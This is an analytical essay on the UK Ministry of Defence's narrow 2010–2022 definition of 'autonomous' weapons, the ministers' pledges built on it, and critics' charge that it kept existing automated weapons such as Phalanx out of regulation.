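# The UK definition of autonomous weapons and the charge that it evaded regulation

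## What did the Ministry of Defence define, and what did it promise?

Most people in the international debate use "autonomous weapon system" to mean a weapon that, once activated, finds and attacks targets without further human intervention. From 2010 to 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence used "autonomous" much more narrowly, for a machine able to understand the purpose behind an order, and no such machine existed. Over the same years British ministers repeatedly promised that the country would not develop autonomous weapons. Critics, including the campaign group Article 36, replied that a promise not to build something impossible would not restrict the UK. How far that charge holds depends first on the exact wording of the promises, because the earliest ones did not use the Ministry's definition.

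### Two ways of drawing the line

A functional definition classifies a weapon only by what it does, however simple its technology. The US Department of Defense adopted one in a 2012 directive, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as a guardian of the law of war, uses a very similar test. A witness who defended such a definition accepted, in evidence to the UK Parliament, that it covers air defences on warships and the active protection weapons on tanks, and that a mine would count as "a very rudimentary autonomous weapon system".

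The UK definition depended instead on what the machine could understand. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, and in its automatic mode it fires without anyone approving each shot. It is an autonomous weapon under the functional definition, but the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) lists it under existing *automated* systems, in service since the 1980s.

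Without the talks in Geneva, this dispute might have stayed among specialists. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty through which states restrict or ban particular weapons. Decisions require consensus, so a single state can block a result. States began discussing "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) at informal CCW meetings in 2014, and in December 2016 they agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to take the subject further. In December 2017, the Ministry of Defence (2017) wrote to campaigners that the "characterisation" of LAWS was one of three matters on the group's programme for 2018. A state's definition was therefore also its proposal for what the talks should cover.

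No weapon operates in a legal vacuum in the meantime. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all of them. The Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) sets out the duties that matter most here: before an attack, the attacker must verify that the target is military, take all feasible precautions to limit civilian losses, and make sure that the incidental harm is not disproportionate. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds a duty to check whether each new weapon is lawful. (The campaign group took its name from this article. The legal check itself is the "weapon review".)

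### The definition, piece by piece

The text first appeared in May 2010 in the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Joint Doctrine Note 3/10). It has four elements.

Under the Ministry of Defence's definition, an autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Higher-level intent is the purpose behind an order. If a commander wanted a road kept open overnight, a machine with this ability could work out for itself what that required, instead of needing a route, a list of things to look for and a rule for each.

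The system must then act "from this understanding and its perception of its environment", taking whatever action will bring about a desired state of affairs. A homing missile perceives its surroundings and acts on them, often very well, but it fails the test because its actions don't follow from an understanding of intent.

The system must also be able to choose among several courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". A supervised system can therefore still be autonomous, as long as it could operate without supervision. This requirement is the closest to the functional definition, and without the two requirements before it, the two definitions would differ fairly little.

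Finally, the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be. The word "may" suggests that the drafters saw unpredictable actions as a likely consequence of autonomy rather than a further test for it.

The Ministry also defined an automated system as one that responds to its sensors by following pre-defined rules, so that anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. The same note classes an aircraft that completes its whole mission, from take-off to landing, without human intervention as "fully automated", and it includes target detection and recognition among the functions that designers might automate. So the absence of a human, which is the test in the functional definition, does not make an automated system autonomous under the British definitions.

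The Ministry explained that autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware", with responses at least as good as those of a manned aircraft and the same situational understanding as a human. No aircraft in service or in development qualified. The definition also excluded a program that merely reads a commander's instruction and plans a search pattern, though such a program arguably understands something. The Ministry expected manufacturers to soon be selling machines with very complex control rules as "autonomous", so it specified in advance that any such machine shown to follow pre-written rules and lack human-level understanding would count only as automated.

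Read strictly, neither definition covers a weapon that has learned from examples to recognise a tank. Such a weapon does not follow pre-written rules in any ordinary sense, and nobody can predict its output with confidence from its program. It also lacks human-level understanding. The drafters of 2010 were probably not thinking of such machines.

### From aircraft vocabulary to weapons policy

The 2010 note, written four years before the Geneva talks, shows no sign that its drafters had arms control in mind. According to its preface, unmanned aircraft had developed in an "almost chaotic" manner, and even within the UK people used "autonomous" and "automated" in widely differing senses, so soldiers, companies and academics misunderstood one another. The note defined an "autonomous system" without mentioning weapons in the definition, and it expressly excluded cruise missiles and guided bombs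 from the category of unmanned aircraft. Its other chapter sorts aircraft by weight. The note also ranked fairly low as a document, because joint doctrine notes meet urgent needs and skip the formal external approval that full doctrine publications go through.

Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 replaced it on 30 March 2011. The Ministry of Defence kept both definitions and nearly all of the accompanying explanation, but it no longer required an automated machine's rules to be "pre-written", which slightly widened that category. It also qualified the claim that no existing aircraft was autonomous with the words "by the definition of autonomy in this JDN", acknowledging that the claim depended on how autonomy was defined. The note added that no definition could satisfy every community.

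The larger change came with a Joint Doctrine Publication dated August 2017, the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017). Its publication page gives the release date as 12 September and notes that a January 2018 amendment clarified that the UK operates these aircraft in compliance with national and international law. The definitions did not change, and the "self-aware" gloss was dropped from the terminology chapter. But the ministry now warned its staff that the two terms mattered because they "are tied to UK policy on the use of autonomous weapons" and to the British reading of international law. Paragraph 4.17 explicitly applied the test to weapons. The ministry described "fully autonomous weapons systems" as machines able to understand higher-level intent and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight, and said that they did not exist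 and were unlikely to in the near future.

Officials had taken this step before the doctrine did. A government letter of 6 January 2017, reproduced in full in Article 36's *UK government*, defines LAWS by the 2010 elements but sets a slightly higher bar by requiring the machine's perception of its environment to be "sophisticated". In October the Ministry told Parliament that it would share its thinking on autonomy at the CCW, "notably as set out in" the new aircraft doctrine, so vocabulary meant for drone crews had become a negotiating position. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries the answer in *Weapons* (2017).

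The first serious challenge to the Ministry's definition of an autonomous system came in April 2018, when a House of Lords committee called the British definitions "clearly out of step" with those of the rest of the world, as Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports. The Ministry replied on 1 May that it had no plans to change its definition, according to Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Joint Concept Note 1/18, on human-machine teaming, followed later that month. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) reports that the note kept the "endorsed definition", though an annex allowed that the term had other uses. The definition remained in place until 2022.

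### The promises

The Ministry of Defence made its first pledge in the 2011 note, a few chapters after the definition. It wrote that it "currently has no intention" of developing systems that "operate without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". The pledge does not use the definition and depends on whether a human takes part, regardless of what the machine understands.

Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, brought this wording to Parliament in March 2013. In a written answer of 7 March, quoted in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), he limited it to attack, saying that no planned *offensive* system would be able to prosecute targets without involving a human in the command decision. He was less careful on 26 March, when Lord Harris of Haringey asked about a weapon that is "automatic and involves no human intervention before it discharges", according to the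 transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2013). Lord Astor agreed that this was very different from a remotely operated drone, and said that the Ministry had no current intention of developing systems "that operate without human intervention".

Taken literally, the pledge covered a great many automatic weapons. Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, asked whether Britain was giving up defences that react by themselves to missiles and torpedoes. Lord Astor did not answer yes or no. He explained that an automatic system reacts in the same way each time, like a car's gearbox, while a fully autonomous one relies on artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions from complex inputs, with results that nobody can fully predict. This is close to the doctrine's distinction, but it does not require an autonomous system to understand intent. Lord Astor had therefore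 begun to narrow the pledge in the same exchange, without relying on the intent test.

Three months later the government moved even closer to the functional definition. According to Article 36, the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt agreed in a Commons debate on 17 June 2013 that fully autonomous weapons are those which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) quotes him as saying of the MP who had proposed it, "Her definition was correct". In the same speech he said that the UK did not possess "fully autonomous weapon systems" and had "no intention of developing them". He also said that such systems did not yet exist, which is hard to reconcile with the definition he had just accepted, given that Phalanx had been at sea for decades. His position was muddled, but it was the official one.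 Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014) shows that when a peer asked in November 2014 whether the government had a policy on LAWS, Lord Astor referred him to Burt's speech.

Burt's sentence stayed in use longer than his definition. Earl Howe repeated it in December 2016, in an answer preserved in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016), and it appears almost unaltered in paragraph 2.6 of the 2017 publication, just after the table that defines an autonomous system by higher-level intent. Paragraph 4.18 gives a second, apparently narrower version, in which the UK has no intention to develop "armed autonomous *aircraft* systems". It begins by saying that this is clear from "the information above", and paragraph 4.17, directly above, describes machines that understand intent. In the January 2017 letter in Article 36's collection, the official made the dependence on the definition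 explicit, writing that "based on this definition" fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

The wording of the promise stayed the same between 2013 and 2017, but by 2017 it no longer covered most of the weapons it once had. The definition Burt had accepted included weapons that chose and attacked their own targets by following rules, but the 2017 definition classed these as automated, so the pledge did not apply to them.

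The Ministry of Defence's public statement on the new doctrine, *Defence in the media* (2017), dated 10 September, said that the UK "opposes the development of armed autonomous weapons systems", which was stronger wording than the doctrine's. The statement did not define these systems, but in it the armed forces minister, Mark Lancaster, promised that British weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* read the doctrine as a renewed commitment not to develop LAWS, which it would have welcomed if the definition had been less far-fetched. The 2018 concept note repeated that the Ministry had no plans to develop LAWS, and again included the endorsed definition.

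The older wording remained in use. UK Defence Journal's *UK no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons* quotes a later defence minister, Jeremy Quin, ruling out systems that work "without *any* human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". The added "any" weakens the pledge, since one human at one point in the chain would satisfy it. In another answer, undated, in Parallel Parliament, the Ministry said it had no plans to "develop, procure or operate" fully autonomous weapons. This is broader than the other answers, since the standard sentence covers only possessing and developing them.

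The 2013 wording was also weak because it depended on what counts as human intervention, just as the accompanying promise of permanent "human control" depended on what counts as control. Lord Astor's example was naval personnel who set the parameters before a defensive system runs in automatic mode, and the 2017 publication also gives the example of a person "setting appropriate parameters". Article 36 had objected in April 2013 that somebody always sets the parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon. If setting parameters counts as human intervention, a promise not to build weapons that operate without it excludes very little, however "autonomous" is defined.

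The UK government still used Burt's sentence after the Ministry had dropped the higher-level-intent test. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, it again said it had no intention of developing "fully autonomous weapon systems". By then the term meant weapons that operate without "context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability.

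## Why did the Ministry set the threshold so high?

The Ministry gave its reasons piecemeal, in doctrine, letters and answers to Parliament. Most of them are good reasons to treat some weapons differently from others, but much weaker reasons to set the threshold at a machine that understands intent as well as a person does.

### Law and predictability

The oldest reason for the high threshold is legal. In 2010 the Ministry of Defence wrote that it had procedures for clearing automated systems for military use, but that autonomous systems might be hard to clear under existing law because their actions "may not be easily or reliably predicted". But in the same paragraph it expected advanced machines to respond better than people in many situations, since machines do not forget their orders or suffer from stress.

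Predictability matters because reviewers have to judge whether a weapon is lawful before it enters service, and commanders have to judge whether an attack is lawful before it begins. By 2017 the Ministry of Defence expected its reviewers to need design specifications, statements of intended use and the results of performance tests. That evidence is much more useful for a machine that follows known rules than for one that works out its own course of action once deployed. A machine's category therefore affected whether the Ministry could expect to clear it at all.

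But a weapon can be unpredictable without understanding anything. The Ministry itself conceded in 2017 that predictability "is likely to be inversely proportional to mission and environmental complexity". A rule-following weapon over open sea, with one kind of object to look for, will probably do what its designers expect. Over a city it will meet thousands of things they never thought of, and knowing every rule in its program may not help much. If unpredictability is the legal problem, the line belongs wherever weapons stop being predictable, and some weapons will reach that point long before they have anything like human understanding. (The Ministry did not leave such weapons unchecked, since automated weapons also had to pass a weapon review. They were just outside the pledge.)

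A government official, Annabel Jenkin, made a second legal argument in the Ministry of Defence letter of December 2017. She denied that the definition allowed the UK to develop weapons with "an unacceptably high degree of autonomy". She wrote that international humanitarian law was already sufficient to control LAWS, and that such weapons would very probably be illegal because they could not distinguish civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm as the law requires.

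This seems inconsistent with the 2010 note, in which an autonomous aircraft understood its situation at least as well as a human. If a machine that perceptive cannot make the legal judgements, a simpler one certainly can't. By contrast, the Ministry's concept note of May 2018, *Human-Machine Teaming*, suggested that some highly automated weapons might prove to comply with the law better than the alternatives, and that a state might then struggle to justify not using them. If anything reconciles these positions, it is the assumption that with an automated weapon a person has already made the legal judgement, for which the Ministry's best example was a gun.

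### Phalanx and C-RAM

Phalanx, the warship gun described earlier, was later developed into C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar), which has a similar automatic mode. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence defended these modes by arguing that a rocket may arrive before any person could react, and that where it can clearly show this, it is easier to show that an automatic response is lawful. The Ministry also argued that the automatic modes are designed only to destroy incoming rockets in self-defence, that the rounds self-destruct, which reduces the danger to anyone underneath, and that the weapon works "within very limited parameters" set beforehand by a person.

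This argument is convincing for Phalanx. The target is a munition, a human would react too slowly, and the person who switches on the automatic mode knows fairly precisely what the gun will shoot at. Lord West had asked in 2013 whether the pledge would make the Navy lose such defences. If the government had answered "yes", it would have put crews at risk for the sake of a definition.

The UK definition of an automated system requires none of these features. A weapon can follow pre-set rules and still be offensive, operate when there is plenty of time for a human decision, and target vehicles or people. For example, an army could send out a drone to patrol forty kilometres of road for six hours and attack whatever its sensors match to a tank. A person would have set that drone's parameters too. The Ministry called the parameters "very limited" when describing Phalanx but only "appropriate"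 when stating its general policy three paragraphs later. It did not give a maximum area, a maximum duration or a list of permitted targets in either place.

Human-set parameters do not exclude Phalanx from being an autonomous weapon under a functional definition either. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry after the Ministry had withdrawn the 2017 publication, counted as autonomous any weapon that can identify, track and strike pre-specified kinds of target "within the parameters established by human agents". On this view, autonomous weapons normally have such parameters, and the useful question is how tightly they limit the weapon.

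The Ministry could have called Phalanx autonomous without giving it up, since states can put a weapon in a regulated category and still permit it on conditions. But it had some reason to be nervous, because campaigners were asking for a ban, and a weapon outside the category is safer from a ban than one that depends on an exemption. Still, a person could worry about the Navy's defences and support a ban. Lord West had that worry, and according to Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*, he also urged the government to work for an international norm banning LAWS. British diplomats went further than seeking an exemption and held that the talks should leave out today's highly automated weapons altogether, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Keeping Control* (2021).

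### The guarantee of human control

The Ministry could reply that all this puts too much weight on the definition, because the real safeguard was a separate promise. In its 2017 publication, the Ministry promised that the operation of British weapons "will always be under human control", as an absolute guarantee of oversight, authority and accountability. This covered every weapon, automated or autonomous, so if the promise held, the height of the threshold would hardly matter.

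The Ministry also argued that it had no motive to break the promise. It said commanders and politicians were "highly unlikely to want" fully autonomous systems, since these would limit their own decisions. It said the armed forces needed "increasing automation, not autonomy", such as a remotely piloted aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. This example doesn't settle the dispute, because even a functional definition would exclude an aircraft whose strikes a person authorises. The disputed weapons fall between this aircraft and a machine that understands intent, and how far the promise restricts them depends on what "control" means.

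The Ministry did not define human control. When Lord West asked about meaningful human control, the standard that Article 36 had proposed, the government called it "an emergent concept which the UK is mindful of and working to define", as Article 36 reported. In her letter of December 2017, Jenkin restated the commitment to human control but also listed meaningful human control among the terms for which the Geneva experts should establish a working definition. According to Parallel Parliament, Earl Howe repeated the guarantee in January 2019, in reply to a question about weapons that could operate without meaningful human control. It is odd to call this guarantee "absolute" when the meaning of its terms is still under negotiation.

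One passage in the 2017 publication has more substance. The Ministry reasoned that on long missions in complex surroundings, whoever holds legal responsibility must exercise "some level of supervision throughout", which implied that any armed system would need a two-way data link to its controllers. Such a rule would have excluded the hypothetical tank-hunting drone if it flew out of contact. But the Ministry presented the requirement as an inference from the law on accountability, and left open whether the supervisor had to approve each attack or only watch. It also observed in the same chapter that an operator who monitors an aircraft, instead of controlling it directly, will be less aware of what it is doing from moment to moment.

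Even a person's approval of each attack may mean little. In the 2018 concept note, the UK Ministry of Defence warned that AI could leave an operator with only one rational choice, creating "the illusion of a human made decision". Officials evidently understood the problem well, but they had not set a standard against which anyone could test the guarantee.

### Three senses of "autonomy"

The concept note also contains the Ministry's most careful defence of its vocabulary, a two-page appendix called Annex A. Annex A begins by conceding that there is no clear and universally agreed boundary between automation and autonomy, because people judge autonomy subjectively and by context, and it distinguishes three contexts.

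In tactical and technical discussion, a system is autonomous if it can cope with its task and surroundings without continuous human control, however simple or complex its programming. Even a landmine can sometimes qualify. This use is close to the functional definition. In ethical or legal debate, the drafters wrote, people often use the word for something with agency and the power to make its own decisions, a description "arguably" reserved for sentient beings. In the third use, autonomy is a matter of degree, which designers can raise or lower for each function of a machine as they balance risk against efficiency.

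The drafters placed the British pledge under the ethical or legal sense of autonomy. They wrote that no machine in the foreseeable future would have that kind of autonomy, and they repeated the pledge "while accepting that systems such as Phalanx CIWS are very highly automated". This gives the Ministry a coherent answer to the charge of contradiction, because Phalanx could be autonomous in an engineer's sense without being autonomous in the sense the pledge addressed.

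Annex A's explanation is less convincing as an answer to the charge of evasion, for two reasons. First, it misdescribes the legal debate. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross were both discussing rules for weapons when they defined autonomy by function, and neither required agency. Second, it raises the threshold from understanding intent to something like sentience. The annex says that all machines will act because some person set them to a task. If that is enough to rule out autonomy, no weapon that a person switches on can breach the pledge.

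Article 36 nevertheless welcomed the annex because the third sense treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Officials can then discuss how much human involvement each function needs without first agreeing on which machines count as autonomous. The group saw this as a way out of the "straightjacket" of the official definition and thought that pressure from Parliament had probably produced it. The timing leaves room for doubt about Parliament's influence. According to the official page for the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)* (2018), the Ministry released the note on 18 May 2018, only about a month after the Lords committee had reported, though individual members of Parliament had been pressing ministers for longer.

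### Do broad definitions catch too much?

The UK Ministry of Defence also concluded that governments should be wary of creating legal obligations before the technology is possible or even understandable. Its concept note gives the example of Nevada, where legislators wanted to allow driverless vehicles on public roads and defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substitutes AI for human decisions. Modern cars do this all the time, for instance when they brake to avoid a crash, so the law placed heavy restrictions on ordinary sales and the state soon repealed it.

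Academics with no stake in British policy make the same objection. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November, conclude that the functional definition, which they call the "standard view", is too broad. It covers landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on enemy radars), all of which armed forces have had for decades. Read literally, it also covers combat dogs, and arguably human soldiers, since both can select and engage targets without further instructions. It might even cover a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. They argue that a term covering both an armed drone and a chatbot will confuse most discussions more than it helps them.

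They make a similar complaint about the definition of LAWS from the GGE's 2026 meetings, which covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". An interceptor built only to hit missiles could meet that definition, because the debris could fall on a town and kill people.

A broad definition can be narrowed without setting the threshold as high as the Ministry did. Lundgren and Wood easily exclude dogs and soldiers by adding the term "machine-based". The old interceptors are a more serious problem, and they accept that their amended functional definition still covers Phalanx. They keep that definition as a base and propose adding further terms for particular purposes, such as whether a weapon targets people or objects. They also reject very demanding definitions, including the withdrawn British one, so their objection is only to using a broad definition on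 its own. Similarly, Nevada could fix a law that mistakenly covers anti-lock brakes by exempting them, without reserving the word "autonomous" for a car that understands its passengers.

The Ministry's narrow definition had some parallels elsewhere. Lundgren and Wood see a similar demand for higher agency in Canadian discussions. According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, an article on the Geneva debates, France's 2016 definition limited LAWS to mobile systems that adapt to their surroundings, select and fire on targets without any human validation, and have no link of communication or control to the chain of command. At the 2017 talks, France and Italy argued that autonomous weapons concerned only future technology, while Egypt said that the category could include existing systems, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The UK called for a collective definition at the same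 meeting and put forward its own understanding of the term.

So the UK was not alone in wanting to limit the talks to weapons that nobody yet had, but the French test was different. An engineer can check whether a weapon has a working link to its commanders, whereas there is no agreed way to check whether it understands intent. France later made more room for intermediate cases. In its *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), France still excluded automated systems, but wrote that autonomy would enter weapons gradually and that the rules should therefore treat "fully" autonomous weapons as a separate class within LAWS.

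### The refusal of 2018

The government had a good opportunity to set out all these reasons in 2018. The Lords committee had asked it to convene a panel of military and AI experts and, within eight months, to align its definition with those used elsewhere. The formal reply, the UK Government's *AI in the UK* (2018), published on 28 June, addresses this point in a single short paragraph that repeats, nearly word for word, the answer a minister had given Parliament on 1 May.

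The UK Government again declined to change the definition. Its only stated reason was that the GGE in Geneva was still considering the matter and had not agreed on a definition or on the characteristics of LAWS. It said the UK would keep taking part and try to reach agreement as early as possible. The reply does not mention predictability, Phalanx, the dangers of a broad definition or the proposed panel. A later written answer, in Parallel Parliament, again cited the lack of consensus in Geneva.

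The lack of an agreed definition was a weak reason for the UK to keep its own, because it left the UK equally free to adopt another. The committee had also complained that the British definition was making agreement harder, and the government can't answer that complaint by pointing out that there is no agreement. A better argument would have been that a state should not revise its position alone in the middle of a negotiation. Ministers came close to this in November 2017, when Mark Lancaster told the Commons that the task was to get an internationally agreed definition through the CCW.

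In July 2018, Article 36 unexpectedly supported the government's reluctance to rewrite the definition at once. It wrote that it was "probably prudent" for the UK not to rush, because views in Geneva still differed and a consensus was forming around human control instead. The group wanted officials to focus on specifying what control a person must keep when a weapon identifies a target and applies force to it at a particular place and time.

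## How could the definition shield existing weapons from regulation?

The critics' case against the British definition has four steps, though they made it over several years and none of them set out all four in one place.

1. No foreseeable weapon meets the definition. In July 2018, Article 36 wrote that the requirement to understand higher-level intent made autonomous weapons "technologically infeasible" for the foreseeable future. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared twelve official definitions and thought AI "very unlikely" to gain the abilities that the British one required.
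2. A pledge or ban that uses the definition therefore restricts nothing. Article 36 wrote that a British promise not to acquire such weapons could "appear progressive without actually applying any constraint". Taddeo and Blanchard said the same of bans.
3. Weapons that already select and attack targets count as automated instead. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, people either leave such weapons in a grey area between the two categories or mistakenly treat them as "automatic", and so miss the chance to deal with the ethical and legal problems.
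4. The debate moves to hypothetical machines. In September 2017, Article 36 complained that the UK had not engaged with concerns about weapons "already on the cusp of development". The House of Lords committee that called the British definitions "clearly out of step" in April 2018 also found, as Article 36 reported, that the government's definition "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition".

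Taddeo and Blanchard point to China as another country open to this criticism. China supported a ban on using LAWS, but its 2018 definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill regardless of circumstances, and that learn in ways exceeding human expectations. A ban based on that definition would not affect any weapon that a person could switch off.

Lundgren and Wood turn the complaint into a general rule that a basic definition should be "time-neutral", meaning that nobody has designed it to ensure that the thing defined does, or does not, exist yet. They use the British definition as an example of what to avoid. The rule is hard to apply because a good definition can describe something that doesn't exist. Nobody has built a base on Mars, for example, but "Mars base" doesn't need a new definition. The fault is setting a threshold *so that* nothing will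 reach it, and to show that, a critic needs to know something about why the drafters set it.

### The "small technical step"

Article 36 was alarmed by a passage in the 2011 doctrine note, but its paper of April 2013 does not criticise the higher-level-intent test. The passage contained an early version of the Ministry of Defence's example of the searching aircraft, in which a supervisor decides whether to attack. The Ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there for the aircraft to fire "based solely on its own sensors, or shared information", without consulting a human. It added that "this would be entirely legal" if the Ministry could show that the controlling system properly assessed necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and that the attack satisfied the rules of engagement.

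The note's next paragraph is much more cautious. In it, the Ministry expected the software testing to be extremely expensive, thought that judging proportionality would probably require artificial intelligence, and made its first pledge about human intervention. The Ministry was describing a legal possibility and had not announced a programme.

Still, the passage shows how a weapon that attacks by itself could end up classed as automated. The note puts the "small technical step" under the heading "Increasing Automation" and the caveats about the same aircraft under "Increasing Autonomy". The Ministry evidently found the distinction hard to keep to, since later in the chapter it refers to "autonomous weapon systems such as C-RAM", a gun it had called "fully automated" a few pages earlier.

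Article 36 objected mainly to the Ministry's view of the law. The Ministry had described distinction and proportionality as problems that were "difficult for a machine to solve", as if they had definite solutions. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and no formula determines when harm becomes excessive. Article 36 argued that a person has to make a moral judgement, and that the law has force because people who could break it choose to comply. On this view, if software made these judgements, the nature of the law would change, however well the software performed.

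A government lawyer could accept all of this and still defend the passage. The Ministry said only that such an attack would be lawful *if* the system could assess the legal principles. If no system can, as Article 36's argument implies, then the passage permits no such attack.

Paragraph 4.16 of the Ministry of Defence's 2017 publication repeats the example of the searching aircraft almost word for word, up to the statement that an attack authorised by a human would comply with the law. It leaves out the "small technical step" that came next in the 2011 note. The Ministry explained in general terms that the new publication was primarily doctrine and had left out the note's "conceptual element".

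Drone Wars, a campaign group, gives a less flattering explanation in *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*. It says press coverage of the 2011 note "so horrified" the Ministry that it removed the note from its website for six months, and suggests this might be why the replacement was "so bland". Both explanations could be true. Either way, the Ministry's example of useful automation now ended with a human decision, and that passage no longer described how easily a designer might remove the human.

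### Meaningful human control

Article 36 wanted a rule that did not depend on how intelligent the machine was. In the 2013 paper, it proposed that every individual attack should be under "meaningful human control", which had three requirements. The people responsible must have enough information about the target area, the reason the system has proposed a particular object as a target, the aim of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

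The word "individual" is important because Article 36 thought that control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed fresh consideration of the target, the surroundings and the effects. It accepted that one attack may include several target objects. Article 36's later *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* calls for human control over how long a system operates and the size of the area in which it operates. It also calls for people to understand the system's "target profiles", the patterns that trigger an attack, including which innocent objects might match them.

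Taddeo and Blanchard argue that a machine can in principle operate independently and still be under some form of human control, which is a reason to separate control from autonomy in this way. A state can then decide how much control it wants without first settling how autonomous the machine is. Separating the two also deprives states of an excuse not to regulate. Russia, for instance, had acknowledged precedents for banning weapons in advance, but argued that people's understanding of LAWS was still too approximate for a ban. That argument has little force against a standard that applies to weapons already in service.

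The standard has its own vague terms, however. Somebody has to decide how much information is "adequate" and where one attack ends and the next begins. A pilot who fires four missiles at a column of tanks is probably making a single attack, while a drone that patrols for six hours and finds tanks in three villages is probably making several. Many real cases will fall between these two, and a government could look for a loophole there.

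### Two missiles and a drone

The 2011 note mentions two British missiles, ALARM and Brimstone, that are useful for comparing the definitions. The Ministry of Defence wrote that, where targets are easily distinguished and there is little clutter, "a degree of autonomous operation is probably achievable now", and that data from the two missile programmes would be directly relevant.

ALARM, an anti-radiation missile, is one of the older weapons that Lundgren and Wood count as autonomous under the functional definition. An aircrew can launch it without choosing a particular radar, and its sensor then determines which transmitter it hits. Under the UK definitions it is automated, because it follows a rule about which signals to target, and anyone who knows the rule can predict that it will home in on a matching signal, though not necessarily which one.

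Brimstone is an anti-tank missile with a radar seeker. Under a functional definition, whether it is autonomous depends on how the crew uses it. It is not autonomous if they mark a vehicle for it to hit, because a person has selected the target, but it is autonomous if they fire it towards an area and leave the seeker to find a vehicle. Article 36 (2023) makes a similar distinction, defining autonomous weapons as systems that use sensors to determine "where and when force will occur" without a person specifically setting this. The UK definitions class Brimstone as automated in both cases, so an official who relied on them would have no reason to record which way it was used.

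Suppose a drone carries an image classifier, a program trained on many thousands of labelled photographs. The program gives each object in view a score between 0 and 1 for "tank", and the drone attacks anything that scores above 0.9. It would attack an abandoned tank as readily as an advancing one, because it does not understand why the commander wants tanks destroyed. The drone is therefore not autonomous under the UK definition, although it clearly is under the functional definition.

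It is harder to say whether the drone is automated under the UK definition. An automated system must follow a "pre-defined set of rules", and the drone arguably does, since its calculations and the 0.9 threshold are fixed before take-off. But under the definition, knowing the rules must also make the output predictable, and the drone fails this second condition. The engineers could read every number in the classifier and still not know whether a tractor under a tarpaulin would score 0.4 or 0.95 until they ran the program.

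The Ministry would probably have called the drone automated anyway, as it did any rule-following machine without human-level understanding. This would have put the drone outside the pledge, as the critics feared. It would also have falsely reassured commanders, because the official category implied that the weapon's behaviour was predictable.

The functional definition handles this drone better, but not perfectly. It puts the drone in the same class as ALARM, even though a trained classifier is much harder to predict than a missile that follows a radar signal. Taddeo and Blanchard found that only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning, and they criticised the American and Red Cross definitions for leaving it out. They were particularly concerned about weapons that go on learning after deployment, since such a weapon is no longer the one that the lawyers reviewed. (The drone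 in the example stopped learning before it left the factory.)

The critics do not agree on a replacement, though. Taddeo and Blanchard propose a definition based on a machine's ability to change its own internal states without direct intervention, whether or not it can learn. Lundgren and Wood object that weapons able to rewrite themselves in this way could not pass the legally required tests, which would make autonomous weapons unlawful by definition. They class the proposal as "demanding", like the withdrawn British definition. This is a little harsh, since Taddeo and Blanchard say that even a rule-based system can qualify.

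### Motive and effect

A definition can shield weapons from regulation even if nobody intended it to. The strongest evidence against intent is that the drafters wrote the UK definition in 2010, before there were any talks to evade.

The 2011 note also includes material that an evasive author would surely have left out. The Ministry of Defence reported that most estimates put artificial intelligence, as opposed to clever automation, five to fifteen years away, or between 2016 and 2026. It did not say that such a system would automatically meet its definition of autonomy, but it plainly did not regard the subject as remote. It warned that time might be running out for debate and said the UK must quickly establish a policy on acceptable machine behaviour.

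Officials' later statements look more suspicious. The definition that the Foreign Office submitted to the Geneva talks in 2016, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, is stricter than the original. Under it, an autonomous weapon had to understand, interpret and apply intent, based on a "precise understanding" of what the commander meant to do and, "perhaps more importantly", why. By 2017 the Ministry of Defence was saying that fully autonomous weapons were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all". Officials took these positions while diplomats were discussing regulation. They may have wanted to keep real weapons out of the talks, or they may only have been trying to explain what the 2010 wording meant.

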